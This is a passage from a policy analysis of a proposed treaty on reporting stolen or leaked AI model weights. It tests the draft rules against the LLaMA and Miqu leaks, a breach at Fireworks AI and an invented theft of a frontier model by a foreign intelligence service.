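The American position matters most for model weights. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of amendments and wanted a stronger compliance mechanism than the one governments adopted. Under a different president, it rejected the adopted amendments, and on 22 January 2026 it completed its withdrawal from WHO. The CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to show independence from member states' political influence.

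Argentina also gave notice that it was leaving WHO. The Director-General argued that the notice should not count as effective, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026). In May 2026 the other members only "noted" it, according to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026), so Argentina's legal position can still be disputed.

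A treaty on model weights with a powerful secretariat might therefore never include the country with the most frontier developers. Governments would probably accept a secretariat's power to ask questions more readily than a power to publish the answers. If negotiators can get only one of WHO's powers, they should choose the power to ask, because a government's reply goes on record even when the secretariat can do nothing about a false one.

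### Who could notice a stolen model

A secretariat can ask about a theft only if it has heard something. For a public leak this is easy, but a thief who runs the model in a closed data centre may leave nothing for outsiders to find:

| Source of evidence | Public leak | Private theft |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings on websites and forums | Almost certain, often within hours | Only if the thief sells or posts a copy |
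| The model's behaviour | Anyone can test the files | Only if outsiders see what the copy produces |
| Foreign intelligence | Rarely needed | Possible, but the service may keep quiet |
| Whistleblowers | Rarely needed | Possible if the developer or government knows |

A government has little to gain from hiding a public leak. In the example, if exposure is certain, silence costs $150 million and reporting costs $100 million, even without a treaty. Governments do need an incentive to report private thefts.

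**Intelligence services** are the closest equivalent to radiation monitors for private thefts, since they may find the files on a rival's server. Gomez and colleagues describe influence campaigns linked to Russian military intelligence that left no trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors detected them. But those campaigns put their material on the open internet, where outsiders could study it. A spy service using a stolen model to look for software flaws has no reason to publish anything.

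An intelligence service that discovers a theft may also stay silent to protect its source. It would be more willing to talk if it could prompt the secretariat to ask a question without having to explain how it learned of the theft.

The thief also knows about the theft and can choose when to reveal it. If the thief is a foreign government, it could threaten to expose a concealed theft just before an election or an important negotiation. This risk gives the victim's government a selfish reason to report early, although a thief who is still using the model will usually prefer secrecy.

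If someone uses a stolen or leaked model in attacks or sells access to it, investigators may recognise the model by its behaviour. But similar behaviour is poor evidence that weights were copied. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. A model can learn to do this from text generated by ChatGPT, without anyone stealing ChatGPT's weights. A resemblance could justify a question from the secretariat, but not a finding that a government had hidden a theft.

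Whistleblowers are the source that a treaty can do most to support. The experts at The Future Society's meeting wanted the law to void confidentiality agreements that stop staff from warning the authorities about AI hazards. That helps if a company is hiding a theft from its government, but if the government is hiding it from other states, employees would instead need a protected way to contact the secretariat.

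Suppose that within a year of a private theft, the chance of exposure is 10% from an intelligence service, 5% from the copy's behaviour and 10% from a whistleblower. If these are independent, the total chance of exposure is about 23%, just below the 24% at which reporting became worthwhile. Doubling the whistleblower's chance to 20% raises the total to about 32%. The figures are invented, but they show that modest protection for whistleblowers could change a government's decision once the treaty has made reporting less damaging and hiding more damaging.

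A government could deter a developer's employees from reporting to the secretariat by classifying every theft, which would make such reports a crime. China's secrecy rules had a similar effect on doctors during SARS. The treaty should therefore bar parties from prosecuting a developer's staff for telling the secretariat that a theft occurred, while allowing parties to keep the method and evidence secret. Governments are unlikely to extend this protection to their own intelligence officers, so a theft that only those officers know about could still stay hidden.

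## Trying the rules on the LLaMA and Miqu leaks and on a frontier theft

The two best-known weight breaches are public leaks, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024. No treaty required a government to tell others about either. They are a useful test of the proposed rules because nobody can adjust the facts to suit the wording. Neither was a secret theft by a spy, so testing the rules on that kind of theft requires an invented case.

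### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The family had four language models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta approved applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case, and its licence banned commercial use. Approved researchers downloaded the model files to their own computers, so Meta depended on them not to pass the files on.

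The arrangement lasted a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly through torrents, as CyberScoop reported. Someone also asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a torrent link. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". It is unclear whether the leaker was an approved researcher.

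Meta asked GitHub to remove at least one copy, calling it copyright infringement "or improper/unauthorized use". The second phrase was a sensible precaution, because it is unclear whether anyone owns copyright in weights. That copy went offline, but the torrents kept working.

LLaMA was strong for its time, matching GPT-3 on benchmarks and sometimes beating it, according to The Decoder. Within weeks, programmers had the smallest version running on laptops, and researchers had trained chatbots from LLaMA, such as Vicuna and Stanford's Alpaca. Stanford had Meta's permission, as VentureBeat notes, so the number of models built on LLaMA doesn't measure the effect of the leak.

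Three months later, on 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of a subcommittee on technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked him to tell them by 15 June how many researchers had received the weights, what risks Meta had assessed and which takedown notices it had sent. They feared fraud and malware, but the misuse they could cite was modest. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca after it gave wrong and troubling answers.

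Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat. Meta had already told reporters in March that it would not give up open research (Fortune, 2023). In July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use them commercially, so it had in effect accepted the kind of public access that the leak had created.

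### Miqu

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. A link to the files appeared on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder.

Outsiders soon suspected that the model came from Mistral, a French developer. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and scored surprisingly well for a model from an unknown developer. VentureBeat reported that some users thought Mistral had staged the leak itself, because the company liked to release models without explanation.

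Three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The customer had received an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 and finished in September 2023. Someone had compressed the leaked version by rounding its weights. It also carried a watermark, which may explain how Mistral traced the leak quickly.

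Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral, rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files. He also told the public to "stay tuned" for better models. This was probably good business, because the leaked model was already out of date and its scores gave Mistral free publicity.

Both models are very weak by today's standards. LLaMA could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. By contrast, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM 5.2 to investigate its July 2026 break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Researchers now credit open-weight models with narrowing China's gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). No government would put LLaMA or Miqu on a list of restricted models today, so it is fairer to compare them with the models available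 when they leaked.

### What each rule would have required

For this test, the United States is the notifying state for LLaMA and France for Miqu:

| Rule | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear theft wording | Doubtful | Probably applies |
| Nuclear accident trigger, original wording | Arguable | Does not apply |
| Draft checklist | No clear answer | No notice |
| Deadline for a notice to all parties | 10 March 2023 | 4 February 2024, if France owed one |
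| Developer's public response | By 8 March 2023 | 31 January 2024 |
| Duties of recipients | Mostly unworkable | Mostly unworkable |

The nuclear theft wording depends on how the files got out, so it fits Miqu better than LLaMA. The customer's employee resembles a worker who walks out with uranium he was allowed to handle, which is an "unlawful taking". Approved LLaMA researchers were allowed to take the files home and keep them. If one of them posted the files, that broke Meta's licence but may not have been an unlawful taking. If the leaker lied to get approval, the wording probably does apply. A government would therefore have had to find the leaker before it knew whether it had a duty to tell other states.

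Both leaks crossed borders immediately, so the accident trigger depends only on whether they could be significant for another state's safety. For LLaMA, Washington could have argued that a model that writes fraudulent messages is no danger to another state, or it could have followed the Australian advice of 1986 and reported a doubtful case. France had a much easier decision about Miqu. According to The Decoder, Miqu was about as good as Mixtral, which Mistral had already given away, or slightly better in most tests. It beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, but a single score is weak evidence of a new danger.

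LLaMA exposes a gap in the draft checklist. Whether a model is on the list depends on misuse tests, and Meta had published no tests of LLaMA's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons. The presumption about untested models doesn't help if the developer has no tested model to compare them with.

LLaMA wouldn't have met the test for unlisted models either, which requires a yes to two of three questions. No hospital abroad relied on a week-old research model, and the investigation had no obvious need of foreign police. An official could answer yes to the third question, whether the leaker's method would work against other developers. He may not have broken into anything, but any company that sends its weights to outsiders runs the same risk. That would still be only one yes. The answers for Miqu are the same.

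Until a developer has run misuse tests, officials could use general benchmarks instead. LLaMA was clearly better than BLOOM, one of the largest models that anyone could then download, so the United States would have had to send a notice. Miqu was not clearly better than Mixtral, so France would not have had to. Large developers now routinely test for misuse, so this substitute would matter mainly for new companies.

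The timetable would have been too slow for both leaks. If Meta suspected the leak on 3 March, it would have had to warn the US government by 4 March. The government would then have had until 6 March to tell the states most closely concerned and until 10 March to tell everyone else, but Fortune had covered the leak by 8 March. For Miqu, the final deadline would have been 4 February, four days after Mensch's post.

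The duties of recipients make little sense once anyone can download the files. Governments would have had to report every sighting of LLaMA within 24 hours, and Washington would have received a huge number of links to the same torrent. They would also have been barred from running a model that Meta was offering to government researchers who applied. The duty to report sightings should end once a leak is public, and the ban on use should not apply to anyone who has the developer's permission.

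For LLaMA, a removal order could have lasted 30 days, until early April. Renewing it would have been hard to justify while the torrents still worked, and the publication of Llama 2 in July would have ended any renewed order. Mistral did not want Miqu removed, and a treaty should not require a government to order the removal of such an ordinary model against the developer's wishes.

### Whether a notice would have told governments anything

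For the basic facts, no. A ministry could read that LLaMA had leaked, download the files and test them.

It could not read how many people had received the weights, how Meta had vetted the recipients or what tests Meta had run. The senators were still asking for this information in June. A good notice would have included some of it in March, although it could not have described tests that Meta never ran. The information would have interested a government deciding how to regulate gated releases, but it would not have helped a hospital.

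Outsiders spent three days guessing who had made Miqu. The French government could have ended the guessing with a notice on the first day, but the timetable would have given it until 31 January, the day Mensch revealed the model's origin himself. He did not name the customer, though the name would have been useful to another developer about to send weights to the same customer.

A public leak therefore needs a simpler procedure. The notifying state could skip the separate warning to the states most closely concerned and send all parties one short notice within three days, with the model's name, its fingerprints and any test results. The notice would still arrive after the news, but it would be authoritative, which matters if people are sharing altered or fake copies.

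### Fireworks AI

The best-documented recent case is a breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, including Notion and Cursor.

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials. In its first disclosure, it said it had found no sign of access to customers' models or data sets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). On 24 October attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider that had been attacked the day before (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). On 9 November Fireworks disclosed that the attackers had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts.

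Accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the models. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) says it was the one in early October. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists unfinished weights among the data from the incident as a whole and says the second intrusion did more damage. Fireworks has not said whose models they were, how capable they were or whether the attackers got complete files. It links the breaches to criminals who break into companies' AI accounts and resell the access, so the attackers may not have been after the weights.

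If none of the models was on the list, a notice would require a yes to two of the checklist's three questions. Hospitals don't rely on an unfinished model, so one answer is no. Another is probably yes, because cloud providers have many customers and the method would probably work elsewhere. The result therefore depends on whether American investigators need foreign help, which only they know. With an unlisted model, officials could also wait for stronger evidence, such as a record of a complete transfer. So far, the likely outcome is no notice.

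The case is more useful as a test of the timetable. According to 杨, Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened. If that had counted as reasonable suspicion about a listed model, Washington would have heard by 25 October, the states most closely concerned by 27 October and all others by 31 October. Notion, a paying customer, heard of the incident on 2 November and did not learn until 6 November that the attackers may have accessed its customers' data. A notice sent on the treaty's timetable would have told every government that received it something it did not already know.

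Fireworks also shows why a government should not close a case after the first reassuring report. One disclosure found no access to models, but another confirmed access a month later. Under the draft rules, officials would have had to set a date to review the case again.

### Why a secret theft needs its own test

The leaks show how easily a trusted recipient can pass on weights and how little a takedown achieves. They also show that some definitions don't work, such as a list that depends on tests nobody has run.

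The LLaMA and Miqu leaks can't show whether a developer would notice a quiet theft, because both models turned up on a public message board. They also don't show whether a government would admit to a theft, since neither the US nor the French government had anything to hide. No foreign state was under suspicion, so nobody had to decide which states to leave out of a warning. And the models were too weak to show how much damage a stolen frontier model could do.

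### An invented theft

Suppose the treaty is in force in January 2027. An American developer, whose shares trade on a US stock exchange, has a listed model with one trillion weights, which take up two terabytes. The developer keeps further copies in rented data centres in Norway and Japan. A foreign intelligence service gets in through a contractor's account and sends the files to a rented server in Brazil. The intruder sends only ten megabits per second, or 108 gigabytes a day, to avoid setting off an alarm.

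| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 0 | Copying begins |
| 22 January | 18 | The intruder finishes copying all two terabytes |
| 23 January | 19 | The developer finds him and blocks outgoing transfers |
| 24 January | 20 | The developer warns Washington |
| 26 January | 22 | Washington sends the first notice, marked as suspected |
| 28 January | 24 | Brazil finds records of the full transfer |
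| 29 January | 25 | The developer must tell its investors |
| 30 January | 26 | Deadline for the notice to all parties |
| 31 January | 27 | Washington puts questions to the suspected state |
| 7 February | 34 | Deadline for an answer |
| 26 February | 53 | First progress report |

**The decision.** On 23 January the developer knows less than the table shows, because the intruder has deleted most of the traffic logs. The surviving logs cover four days and show 432 gigabytes of encrypted data leaving the network, about a fifth of the size of the full model. But if the intruder first rounded the weights to four bits each, a complete copy would be only 500 gigabytes, and 432 gigabytes would be 86% of it.

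Neither figure amounts to a whole copy. But the intruder could read the weight files, and 15 days of logs are missing. Together, these facts are enough for a notice about a listed model, so officials don't need the three questions. They decide in an hour and spend the rest of the 48 hours working out whom to tell.

The rules don't cover a case in which the logs are complete and only 432 gigabytes were taken. An official could reasonably say that nobody has copied the model, but a skilled team with 86% of the weights might rebuild the rest through further training, for far less than it would cost to start again. The technical annex should set a share of the weights above which a partial copy counts as a whole one. Half might do for a start, but researchers would have to test how well further training can restore an incomplete model.

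The first notice goes out on 26 January to Norway and Japan, because they host copies, and to Brazil, because of the server. It also goes to other states with frontier developers, except the one that Washington suspects.

Brazil turns out to matter most. The company that rents out the server keeps 30 days of daily traffic records for billing, and Brazilian police preserve them on 27 January. The server itself is empty, but the next day police find from the records that two terabytes reached it in January and moved on to an address abroad. With this evidence, which the developer's own logs could not provide, the theft is no longer just suspected.

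Under the slowest combination considered earlier, which gives the company 15 days and the government three, Brazil would have heard on 10 February, day 37. By then the company would have deleted at least the first week of records, which covered 756 gigabytes. Records of the remaining 1,244 gigabytes would not have proved that the full-size model had left. The 30-day limit on keeping records is invented, but many companies do delete such records automatically.

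The timetable doesn't say how soon Washington must tell other states that the theft is confirmed. In this case, Washington can tell them in the notice of 30 January. But if Brazil had found the records a day after that notice, Washington wouldn't have had to send another message until the progress report of 26 February. The rules should require a state to report any change from suspected to confirmed within 48 hours.

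The developer's board decides on Monday 25 January that the theft is material, so under American securities law the company must tell investors by Friday 29 January. The treaty gives Washington until Saturday to notify all parties. If Washington waits until then, most governments will learn of the theft from the developer's disclosure to investors.

Washington therefore sends the notice on Thursday. Its investigators would prefer to use the treaty's two-week postponement, but that would be pointless unless the attorney general also delayed the announcement to investors. The treaty and the securities rules set different tests for delay, and the officials in charge of one need not consult those in charge of the other.

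By Thursday the thief has had the full model for almost six days. He may have had a 500-gigabyte compressed copy since 8 January, because transferring it takes less than five days at his speed. A health ministry that acts on the notice at once could still be almost three weeks behind him. It can install updates and restrict remote access before he attacks its hospitals, but it can't assume that he hasn't started.

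**Naming.** The intruder's tools resemble those of one intelligence service, and American officials think there is a 60% chance that this service is responsible. The notice doesn't mention this. The suspected state gets only the short version because an investigation is under way.

On 31 January, with the Brazilian records copied, Washington sends the suspected state a few addresses and asks who controlled them. The state has not answered by 7 February. If innocent states answer 60% of the time and guilty ones 20%, as assumed earlier, silence raises the probability of guilt from 60% to 75%. An accusation would still have a one in four chance of being wrong, and Washington decides to say nothing in public for now, though the rules would also have permitted an accusation.

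Nobody can seize the stolen copy, which is presumably in a government data centre. Norway and Japan check their own copies and find no intruder. Other developers close the flaw in the contractor's software. Once Brazil has disconnected the server, nothing is left to contain, and the remaining work is defensive.

### Two problems the rules leave unsolved

The intruder could also read the developer's research files, which include unpublished work on breaking encryption. This is a realistic worry, since the NSA has warned about such discoveries and, according to Faisal, says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A duty to report stolen weights doesn't cover a stolen research paper, even one that does more harm than the model.

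Washington could mention the files voluntarily. Describing them would show other intelligence services what to steal next, but if Washington said nothing, banks and ministries might put off replacing encryption that the thief could soon break. A treaty could require the notice to include protective steps against everything the thief is likely to have taken, without identifying it. In this case the notice would advise replacing old encryption sooner, and an alert reader would guess from that what had been stolen.

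The other problem is when to stop sending progress reports. The thief will never give the model back, so the case has no clear end, and Washington could close it the day after the first report or keep it open indefinitely. The most natural end point is when open-weight models can match the stolen one at every kind of misuse on the treaty's list, which may take only a few months. But hospitals and banks that still use the model would remain exposed, since the thief can keep studying its weaknesses. The case should stay open until the developer has moved them to a different model.
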